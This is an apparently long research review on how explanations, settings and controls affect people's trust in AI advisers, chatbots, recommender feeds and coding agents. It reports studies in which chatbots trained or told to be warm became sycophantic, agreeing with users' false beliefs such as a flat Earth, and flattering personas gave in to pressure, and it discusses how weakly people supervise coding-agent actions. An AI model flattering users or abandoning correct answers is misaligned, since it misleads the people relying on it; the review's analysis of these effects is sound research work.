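A recent experiment with everyday dilemmas gave people the option to refuse. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and then showed them three AI advisers on eight dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. For someone who valued kindness above achievement, the advisers might argue as follows:

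| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen for advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares values and decision | Go to the party | Being there shows you care | 31% |
| Shares decision only | Go to the party | It strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Shares values only | Stay at home | Friendships last longer if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

People most often wanted to consult the adviser that used their own values to argue for the opposite choice. Park and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted an alternative they could take seriously. But the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire rather than asking. Someone can value kindness more than achievement and still think that this presentation matters more than this party, in which case the "opposite" advice supported the choice they already preferred.

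The participants then considered new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job candidates, and could turn down all three advisers. They did so 12% of the time when they would only consult an adviser, and 38% of the time when it would act for them on the same tasks. They turned down all three 27% of the time when an adviser would draft a message for them to review, though the drafting tasks were different. The preference for the adviser with the opposite recommendation also disappeared.

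People with stronger values were more likely to refuse an adviser. The third of participants whose values differed most in strength chose no adviser in 41% of their drafting choices, compared with 16% for the third whose values differed least. So people with the clearest values for an AI to match may be among the least willing to use it. However, the tasks were hypothetical, and participants chose without seeing what the advisers would do.

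The medics' strong preference for a matched AI does not necessarily conflict with these results. McVay and colleagues matched the AI to decisions the medics had made in similar cases, a closer match than a general questionnaire provides. But their participants could not refuse, whereas in the later experiment over a third of the choices were refusals when the AI would act alone.

### Settings that do nothing

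If people mainly want to feel in control, a setting might please them even if it has no real effect. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested this in *The illusion of control* (2018) with a slider that was supposed to change how popular the posts in a Twitter feed were. In one version, the slider only shuffled the posts. As Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) recount in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, people with this placebo slider were about 1 point more satisfied on a 7-point scale than people with no slider. The people with the placebo slider also easily explained how the posts they saw fitted the setting.

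Hsu and colleagues, including Vaccaro, repeated the test with 762 American adults and found a much smaller effect. Each person browsed a feed for a minute with a working slider, a placebo slider, a button that only swapped the top two threads, or no setting. The largest difference in satisfaction, about 0.13 points on a 7-point scale, was between people with the working slider and people who had a shuffled feed with no setting. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users also found little or no effect.

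One possible reason is that the original experiment showed only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider brought up new posts, so even the placebo slider was useful. In the later experiment, people could scroll for more.

Only 28% of people who had the placebo slider used it. The people who used it seem to have felt slightly more in control and slightly more satisfied, which suggests that the effect depends on people expecting the setting to work. But people chose whether to use it, so users may have differed from non-users in other ways.

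*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* also casts doubt on the idea that choice easily fools people. In its 17 experiments, with 10,825 participants, choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to get a good result.

In the forecasting experiments in the previous section, people accepted a model's forecasts when they could change them by as little as 2 percentiles. That control was weak but real, and the newer evidence gives less reason to think that fake control would work as well, although it concerns satisfaction with a feed rather than reliance on advice.

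### Who should choose?

The best argument for letting users choose the decision threshold is that otherwise the developer chooses it, usually without knowing how much harm a miss or a false alarm would cause in a particular hospital. For example, a clinic that can follow up an alarm with a cheap repeat scan has good reason to accept more false alarms than one where the next step is surgery. If the setting is visible, people can also ask who chose it and why.

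However, a setting can also let people avoid responsibility. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so that a 6 earned six times as much as a 1. When people reported their own rolls, about 95% were honest. Others had a machine report for them and controlled it in different ways:

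| How people instructed the machine | Share who chose honest reporting |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train it | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The dial let people profit from cheating without telling the machine to lie. Part of the drop in honesty may have come from the dial's five middle positions, which people could choose without a clear idea of what the machine would do. The results were similar in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate. When people in a later experiment wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some dishonesty, about the same share as when people set explicit rules.

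A setting that states its consequences may therefore be safer than one with an appealing label. "Find 45 of 50 cancers, with 190 false alarms" is harder to misunderstand than "high sensitivity", and harder to choose without accepting the false alarms. Botzer and colleagues' results partly support this, since students chose better thresholds when they saw what each one implied. But they still gave too little weight to the costs of errors, so clear figures may not be enough.

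Perhaps some preferences should not be adjustable. The triage experiments measured how much medics favour casualties from their own unit, and an AI matched to that preference would apply it to every patient it assessed. The medic might trust the AI more for it, even if they would be unwilling to defend the preference to a patient from another unit. A hospital or an army could let individuals choose among settings it considers acceptable, but then the institution, not the user, would make the most important choice.

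## What do chatbot settings and dashboards do for trust?

A friendlier tone has raised people's trust in a chatbot only slightly, and in one experiment it made them more willing to accept its answers. Five language models also made more mistakes after researchers trained them to sound warmer, though instructing models to be warm had a weaker effect. A dashboard that showed users a chatbot's guesses about them raised or lowered their trust, depending on what they found.

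### What users can change

According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, users can set ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists to More, Default or Less. These settings apply across chats, alongside any chosen personality or custom instructions. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) dates them to December 2025, about a month after OpenAI added styles such as "Professional" and "Quirky".

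OpenAI says the settings let people "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe". Answers with less warmth or enthusiasm are supposed to be as long and complete as before, but OpenAI does not say the same about warmer answers. In its example of a warm answer, ChatGPT tells someone preparing for a job interview to have a few strong stories ready, practise aloud and show curiosity about the team. The cooler answer also recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics. These examples show how changing the tone can also change the content, though they are illustrations rather than test results.

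OpenAI similarly says that personalities do not change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows. They also do not control the style of everything ChatGPT writes. If someone asks for an email or code, for example, ChatGPT follows the request and its context instead.

Other settings do change how the model works on a problem. For GPT-6, OpenAI offers a "Thinking" slider that runs from Instant through Medium, High and Extra High to Pro, which also switches to a different model. Anthropic's Claude has an "Effort" menu and, for some models, a switch that turns thinking on or off. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) mention "Power" presets in ChatGPT Work that combine a model with an effort level.

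A higher effort setting lets a model reason more, which can make its answers more accurate. The studies below concern tone, personality and personal preferences, so they do not show how effort settings affect trust.

### How a slider can act inside a model

The simplest way to build a setting is to add an instruction, such as "be warm", to the text the model receives with each message. Activation steering instead changes the model's activations, its internal lists of numbers, in four steps:

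1. Collect examples of two opposite behaviours, such as recommending expensive restaurants and recommending cheap ones.
2. Run the examples through the model and record the activations, *h*.
3. Find a direction, *v*, that separates the two sets. One way is to subtract the average for one set from the average for the other.
4. Add a multiple of that direction while the model writes its answer: *h′* = *h* + α*v*.

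The slider sets α. Suppose the activations were only two numbers, averaging (5, 1) for expensive restaurants and (1, 3) for cheap ones. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives *v* = (4, −2). If a new request produces activations of (2, 2), setting α to 0.5 moves them to (4, 1), close to the expensive examples. Setting α to −0.5 moves them to (0, 3), close to the cheap ones. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

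Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) tried this on five small open models in *Steerable Chatbots*. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and used its weights as *v*. Stronger steering made the models express a preference more strongly, but text quality fell outside a limited range of steering strengths. The researchers therefore built a slider from −100 to 100 that covered only the usable range.

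They then asked 14 people to plan a holiday, choose gifts, find restaurants and pick recipes, using a different version of the chatbot for each task. The researchers compared people's stated preferences, such as luxury over budget, with those expressed in the chatbot's answers.

| Version | How it learned the preference | Correlation between preference and answers | Times rated most likely to be used again |
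|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | The user described it in words | 0.11 | 0 |
| Slider | The user set it and could change it at any time | 0.46 | 6 |
| Calibration | The user chose between sample answers before the chat | 0.59 | 3 |
| Learning | The software inferred it from the user's replies | 0.26 | 5 |

The correlations for the prompt-only and learning versions were not statistically significant. The result for calibration is probably partly due to users correcting the chatbot. One person's calibration wrongly set a strong preference for budget gifts, so they kept asking for more luxurious ones. Across all users of the calibration version, the strength of the steering had almost no correlation with the preferences in the answers (0.04).

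Each participant's favourite was one of the three steered versions, but none of these scored significantly higher than the prompt-only version for satisfaction, sense of control or likelihood of use. Participants expected the steered versions to be better at remembering their preferences, though.

Bo and colleagues did not measure trust, reliance or accuracy. A preference for expensive restaurants is neither right nor wrong, so an answer that matches it is better for that user. On a factual question, the same slider could make an answer more agreeable without making it more accurate.

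### A dashboard of the chatbot's guesses

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, a Harvard study by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), used similar methods to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them. A dashboard beside the chat displayed the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and wealth, with a confidence percentage for each. The chatbot ran on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model made by Meta.

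To read the guesses, the researchers had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users with known characteristics. After each user's last message, they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at that point. They trained probes on these activations to recognise each characteristic. On artificial conversations held out for testing, the best probes were 94% to 98% accurate.

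The probes were less accurate with real people. After six turns of conversation, their guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, the guesses were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

Users could also correct a guess. If someone set their gender to male, the software added the matching direction to the model's activations while it generated its answer. These corrections changed the content of answers as well as their tone. When the researchers asked about travel to Hawaii, the model's first answer included both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's wealth to low, the answer was that no direct flights were available.

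Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, used the system to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. They tried an ordinary chat, the dashboard without controls and the dashboard with controls. Nearly half found biased answers, often by changing one of the system's guesses about them to see what would happen. One man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day plan after setting his wealth to low. Three people got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

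These discoveries increased trust in some ways and reduced it in others. Ten people linked their trust to the accuracy of the guesses, and being able to correct a wrong guess also increased trust. But evidence of stereotyping often reduced it. One woman who got better answers as a "male" user said she was sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile".

People felt more in control with the dashboard, and they were keen to see the chatbot's guesses (6.1 out of 7) and to change them (6.0). But five found it uncomfortable to see the guesses, and seven worried about privacy.

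The dashboard gave people a reason to change how much they trusted the chatbot, because it revealed something about how the model worked. Even when the model guessed wrong about a user, showing the guess could accurately explain its answer. For example, when the chatbot suggested dresses to a man, the dashboard showed that it had identified him as a woman, and he could correct it. But the tasks had no right answers, so the study does not show whether the dashboard helped people catch factual errors, such as the claim about flights.

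A later study, *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), let people control the chatbot's personality instead of its guesses about them. The 60 participants had eight sliders for traits such as decency, vibrancy and subservience, and the software turned each slider's position into written instructions for GPT-4.1. Participants discussed a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team project with the chatbot, and could move one slider after each exchange.

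Participants' average trust in this chatbot was 3.85, compared with 3.57 for automated systems in general before the study. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues conclude that using the system increased trust. But people may simply trust a capable chatbot more than they trust automation in general. Nobody used the chatbot without sliders, so the sliders' effect on trust is unknown.

### Does a friendlier tone change trust and reliance?

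Tone seems to matter less for trust than how capable a chatbot appears. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 58 people chatted with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 that varied in warmth and competence. Raising warmth from the lowest to the highest level increased trust by 0.6 points on a 7-point scale, while the same change in competence increased it by 2.3. Warmth had a larger effect on how human the chatbot seemed, raising it by 1.3 points.

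Most of the effect of warmth came from raising it from low to medium. Raising it from medium to high made no detectable difference to trust, so making an already fairly friendly chatbot friendlier may do little.

Two experiments by Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne measured what people did as well as what they felt. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 199 people answered six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant diversity. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Some people saw the answers in a neutral tone, and others saw them rewritten with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!". People could also look things up elsewhere.

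The warm tone roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (p = 0.03). Someone who would accept half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about two-thirds of the warm one's. The researchers present this as evidence that warmth causes over-reliance.

But the odds of agreeing with a right answer rose almost as much, by a factor of about 1.9, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth therefore seems to have made people more willing to accept any answer, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Warmth had no significant effect on their accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

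These estimates are rough because the analysis adjusts for the trust and confidence that people reported after seeing the chatbot's answers, and warmth may have affected both. The analysis found no effect of warmth on whether people checked the answers, which depended mostly on the person. 82 people consulted ordinary websites on all six questions, and 63 never did.

In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the same researchers tested warmth together with personal tailoring. They told 407 people about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, and each person decided whether to approve that budget. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and each person decided again.

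Every version of the assistant used the same arguments. Some added praise and emojis, some explained the arguments with analogies from the person's work or hobbies, some did both, and some did neither.

The plain version of the assistant was the most persuasive. When the assistant was either warm or tailored its answers, people's confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less on a 100-point scale than with the plain version. When it did both, it was about as persuasive as the plain version. The researchers suggest that people may have seen praise or personal references as attempts to persuade them. Tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, which may have diluted the arguments.

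Neither feature detectably changed people's trust or their decisions. With every version of the assistant, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Many people were evidently willing to side with a chatbot against experts, even without flattery or a personal touch. Since neither the experts nor the assistant had the right answer, the experiment cannot show whether this reliance was appropriate.

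The two experiments had conflicting results on whether warmth makes people more receptive to a chatbot. Warmth may matter more for factual questions, where people are unsure and have little else to judge by. The difference in tone was also modest in both experiments. People rated even the neutral chatbots as fairly warm, at 4.8 and 4.5 out of 7.

### Does a warmer model make more mistakes?

In these two experiments, the researchers kept the substance of the answers the same. With a real warmth setting, the substance could change too, because the model writes a new answer each time.

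Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how training chatbots to sound warmer affects the substance of their answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses.

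The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of test questions. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on general trivia to 8.6 on medical questions. The gap widened when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
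| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one of the paper's examples, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says it is sorry they feel that way and agrees that the Earth is flat.

The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, more than the average increase for any of the four tests without added emotions or beliefs. Those smaller averages are a better guide to ordinary questions.

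Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on a cold, blunt version of the same responses. Their error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals to 3 points higher, depending on the model and the test condition. This suggests that warmth caused most of the damage. Adjusting for the warm models' shorter answers reduced their average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

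Developers could easily miss the problem because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. These tests do not include questions from people who are upset or have already suggested a wrong answer.

OpenAI's help page does not explain how ChatGPT's warmth setting works. If the setting adds an instruction, the most relevant evidence is a further test in which Ibrahim and colleagues told three of the original models to be warm without retraining them. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than it did with retraining. But when users stated false beliefs, it still fell by as much as 14 points for one model and 12 for another. The researchers did not test ChatGPT's own setting, and newer models may respond differently.

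Other research also suggests the effect depends on the model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 open models personalities that varied in agreeableness. More agreeable personalities often made a model more likely to endorse users' opinions, but some models showed no such link or the reverse.

A model can also become more supportive without changing its verdict. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), nine models responded to accounts of personal conflicts, with and without information about the user. With the information, seven used more validating language, but the models' judgments of who was responsible changed little.

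### When people prefer the less accurate chatbot

People's ratings may not show that a setting has made a chatbot less accurate. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) wrote instructions that gave GPT-5.4-mini different personas, including one that put accuracy ahead of agreement and another that put agreement and validation first. They asked each version factual questions, then repeatedly pressed it to accept a different answer. The accurate persona was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for the most flattering persona.

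Next, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on their emails. People rated the accurate persona as less respectful and less satisfying than the other versions, and as less trustworthy than the model without special instructions. A developer choosing between those two by trust ratings would have picked the model without special instructions, which gave in more easily.

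The flattering personas did not get significantly higher ratings than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly either.

The people who gave these ratings had not seen the factual test, so they did not knowingly reject accuracy. They were discussing matters such as a four-day working week, where a chatbot that disagrees with them is not necessarily right. They may have objected to the chatbot's manner more than its judgement.

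*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who changed their personalisation settings to get less flattery and more criticism. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that the right instructions can help. Their accurate persona, which was told to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, gave in to pressure much less often than the ordinary model. Setting ChatGPT's warmth to Less asks only for a more neutral tone, so it may not have the same effect.

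## Do explanations and controls work in products people use every day?

Controls in everyday products often have some effect, but many people never find them, and the effect can wear off. In a large test of YouTube's feedback buttons, the most effective button prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations and the least effective prevented 11%. Experienced users of an AI coding agent automatically approve more of its actions and interrupt it more often, but usage data can't establish whether they do either at the right moments. There is much less evidence on explanations in everyday use.

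In most experiments so far, researchers paid people to take part, showed them the explanation and told them what the control did. Users of a product have to notice the control, work out what it does and keep using it. Explanations may not help even when the stakes are real. At MIT Solve, GPT-4's justifications made screeners agree with it more often without improving their choices.

### YouTube's feedback buttons

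YouTube lets people dislike a video, remove it from their watch history, mark a recommendation as "Not interested" or ask for no more from a channel. In its *Quantitative study*, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested these options on 22,722 volunteers between December 2021 and June 2022. The volunteers installed a browser extension that could add a "Stop Recommending" button to videos, and Mozilla randomly assigned what the button did. In four groups it sent YouTube one of the four kinds of feedback, and in a control group it sent nothing. A sixth group did not see the button.

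Research assistants then compared rejected videos with those that YouTube recommended afterwards. They called a recommendation bad if it was too similar to a video the person had rejected. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports how many bad recommendations each kind of feedback prevented, compared with the control group:

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
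| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* takes its title from its verdict on the controls, but bad recommendations were fairly rare to begin with. In the control group, about 23 of every 1,000 later recommendations were too similar to any given rejected video. If the best button's 43% reduction held for all recommendations, that number would fall to about 13. Mozilla also acknowledges that one click may not justify suppressing a whole topic, and that some people may have kept watching similar videos.

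The request to block a channel is easier to judge because its intended effect is clear. It cut the rejected channel's share of recommendations from about 0.4% to 0.1%, so it removed most of them but not all.

Only 6,147 people, about a third of those who had the button, rejected even one video. The participants had volunteered for a project about unwanted recommendations, so ordinary users probably give feedback less often.

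People seem to give more feedback when it is easier to do so. Those with the extra button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for people who had only YouTube's own controls, which took at least two clicks from a recommendation. The difference was not statistically significant, because a few people gave very large amounts of feedback. It became significant when Mozilla left out everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times. Excluding people based on their behavior during an experiment can bias the result, but the ratio between the groups stayed about the same (50 to 23).

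### Finding the button and pressing it again

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used automated accounts that each watched 40 videos on one political or anti-religious topic and then tried one way of removing that topic from their recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage, although it was the weakest option in Mozilla's test.

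The automated accounts pressed the button on one recommendation after another and watched nothing else, while Mozilla's volunteers rejected occasional videos and otherwise watched as usual. Together, the results suggest that the button can work when used relentlessly but does little when pressed once. For the automated accounts, no option significantly reduced the recommendations shown beside a playing video, whereas Mozilla found the controls only slightly less effective there than on the homepage.

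Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% did not know about the "Not interested" button. Of those who did, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, which is slightly under half of the whole sample. They rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5 and thought that blocking a channel worked better. That belief conflicts with the results from automated accounts but agrees with Mozilla's results for people.

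TikTok's "Not Interested" option is even harder to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the option with automated accounts that first simulated an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. The researchers copied each account's history to new accounts to test different responses from the same starting point. Skipping videos and marking them "Not Interested" both reduced how often the topic appeared, but marking them usually reduced it more.

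The effect often disappeared when the accounts started watching the topic again. Many feeds soon filled up with it, more often for cooking and fitness than for betting. This is useful for someone who has rediscovered cooking, but one weak evening could undo the setting for someone trying to give up videos about extreme dieting. TikTok's software receives the same signal in both cases, and it evidently gives less weight to an old click on "Not Interested" than to what the person watches now.

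### Newer feed controls

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" feature now lets people state their interests in advance instead of rejecting videos one at a time. They can add or remove topics across the main feed, Reels (short videos) and the Explore page (Ziyauddin, 2026, *Instagram Introduces 'Your Algorithm'*). However, they cannot use it to see more posts from the accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*).

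Meta, which owns Instagram, has also tried to make the feature easier to find and understand. *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in June that Meta was testing new ways to reach the settings, though the tests left out some of users' biggest requests. Meta published a guide to the feature in November, according to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). Neither step shows how many people change their topics, or whether they like the resulting feed better a month later.

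Researchers have measured this only on a small scale. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a 53-day trial of a recommender that its users controlled. Participants changed settings 248 times, asked at least 79 times not to see something again and left 27 pieces of feedback. They rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5. Their click rate on standard recommendations stayed between 65% and 67%, while their click rate on a more varied selection started at 62% and slowly fell. They still valued being able to choose variety when they wanted it.

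People also seem to like giving instructions in their own words. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for logging films, tried a recommender that accepted written requests. They found it much easier to express their preferences with this version than with the ordinary one (6.2 versus 3.2 out of 7) and were somewhat more satisfied with the films (5.7 versus 4.9). But researchers had asked them to try it, whereas only 28% of people touched a placebo slider that Hsu and colleagues put beside a feed.

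More controls do not necessarily feel like more work. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) had ten people compare three sets of controls for their feeds on Bluesky, a social network. Being able to check what a change had done, and fix it if it went wrong, mattered more than the number of controls. An explanation could help people do this if it told them why a post had appeared after they changed a setting.

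### How people set an agent's permissions

An AI agent takes actions as well as giving answers. A coding agent, for instance, may edit files, run commands and install software. Its permission settings are a kind of decision setting because they determine which actions need the user's approval. Users rely on the agent each time they approve an action.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

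Anthropic thinks this shows that people supervise differently as they gain experience, moving from checking each step before it happens to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible because someone who has already vetted every action has little reason to interrupt. However, people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to stay, and they may attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

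Not every interruption is a sign of careful supervision. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), but they also did so because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%) or because they already had enough help to continue alone (7%).

These figures cannot show whether people relied on the agent appropriately, because nobody recorded which actions were right. If an agent makes a mistake in 10 of 100 turns and its user interrupts 9 times, the user may have stopped 9 mistakes or none. Automatic approval is just as ambiguous, because it is sensible for harmless actions that are easy to undo but reckless for some others.

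Anthropic nevertheless argues that people give the agent less freedom than it could handle. It notes that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. But the five-hour figure, an estimate by the evaluation group METR, is for tasks the model completes only half the time, so a developer who supervises such a task may be relying on the model about as much as is warranted. Anthropic also acknowledges that the two figures measure different things, because an agent can finish five hours of human work much faster than a person.

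### Testing whether people catch a dangerous command

According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and, at some point, saw an approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

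In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. If we use 97% as the approval rate for safe actions and the testers' 86.4% as the rate for dangerous ones, *d′* (the ability to tell them apart) is about 0.8 and *c* (the bias toward approving or refusing) is about −1.5. These values would suggest that people could distinguish safe from dangerous actions to some degree, but were so inclined to approve that they still accepted most dangerous ones. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different groups.

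People were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude proposed. Plans appear less often than permission prompts and describe in ordinary language what will happen, so they may be easier to judge. People may also reject a sound plan because they want something else.

Anthropic used these results to justify a new default. Since August 2026, an automated check has approved or blocked most actions in new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. That comparison leaves out safe commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers might also have been more careful on their own projects than in a test environment, but their catch rate still left a lot of room for improvement.

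The new default will also make usage data harder to interpret. A person who never changes it will appear to have chosen automatic approval.

### Careful people who approve without looking

General carelessness does not seem to explain why developers approve agents' actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

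Developers who knew about the risks of agents reported less careful review. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. All of these findings are based on developers' self-reports.

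The prompts often give people too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" shows the command accurately and looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show.

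For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people understand an agent mainly through what they can see, such as its output, file changes, logs and reasoning traces. Participants were much less sure what it did out of view. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software should not treat it as a lasting preference.

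People could avoid the fatigue by setting rules in advance, but this worked badly in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the experiment, 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, one relied on an automated reviewer, and one set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

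People with rules saw fewer prompts (an average of 10.9 instead of 18), but they blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for people who decided on each action individually. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment does not show why people with rules approved more unwanted actions.

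### What European law assumes

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. Very small companies are exempt. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to reach them easily from the feed. The largest platforms must also offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user.

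These duties help people who look for explanations and controls. They do less for the 44% of surveyed YouTube users who had never heard of the site's most useful button, and who are unlikely to see an explanation in the terms and conditions. The law also requires a platform to describe its options but not to show how much each one changes the feed, which Mozilla needed thousands of volunteers to find out.

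The main requirements of the EU's AI Act cover high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. Developers must give the organisations that use these systems enough information to interpret the output. They must also design the systems so that a human overseer can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments have postponed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system has applied since August 2026.

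Under the Act, overseers should remain aware that people may rely too much on a machine. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues were often aware of the risks but still approved actions without close review. Most coding agents are not high-risk systems under the Act, and a trained official who handles a few cases a day may do better than a developer who answers hundreds of prompts. But the evidence gives little reason to expect that awareness and a stop button will be enough. Anthropic argues that laws should not require people to approve every action, and should focus instead on whether people are in a position to intervene. It has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, though the testers' results support its argument against requiring approval for every action.

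The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because the right depends on the high-risk category, it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. It is meant to help people challenge a decision, whereas most explanations in the experiments were meant to help them decide whether to follow advice. A loan applicant can use it to correct a wrong income figure. It would be less useful against the lender with the hidden postcode rule, who could truthfully name the applicant's debts and leave out the rule.

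## Why do explanations persuade, and which designs help people judge?

An explanation helps people judge an AI's answer when it lets them check the answer with much less effort than working it out themselves. Few explanations do this, and people who cannot check an answer often seem to treat the explanation as a sign that the answer is right. Designs that make people think harder usually lead them to accept fewer wrong answers, but often fewer right ones too. In short experiments, people's judgement seems to have improved when the support they received changed with their trust, and when the wording of answers reflected the model's confidence.

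### Answers that are easy to check

Suppose an AI's answer is that 8,633 is not a prime number, and it comes with one of two explanations:

- 8,633 is 89 × 97.
- Most numbers of this size that end in 3 are not prime.

Both explanations are true. Anyone with a calculator can use the first to confirm the answer in seconds, although finding the two factors would have taken much longer. The second makes the answer more likely but does not settle it, because it applies equally well to 8,623, which is prime.

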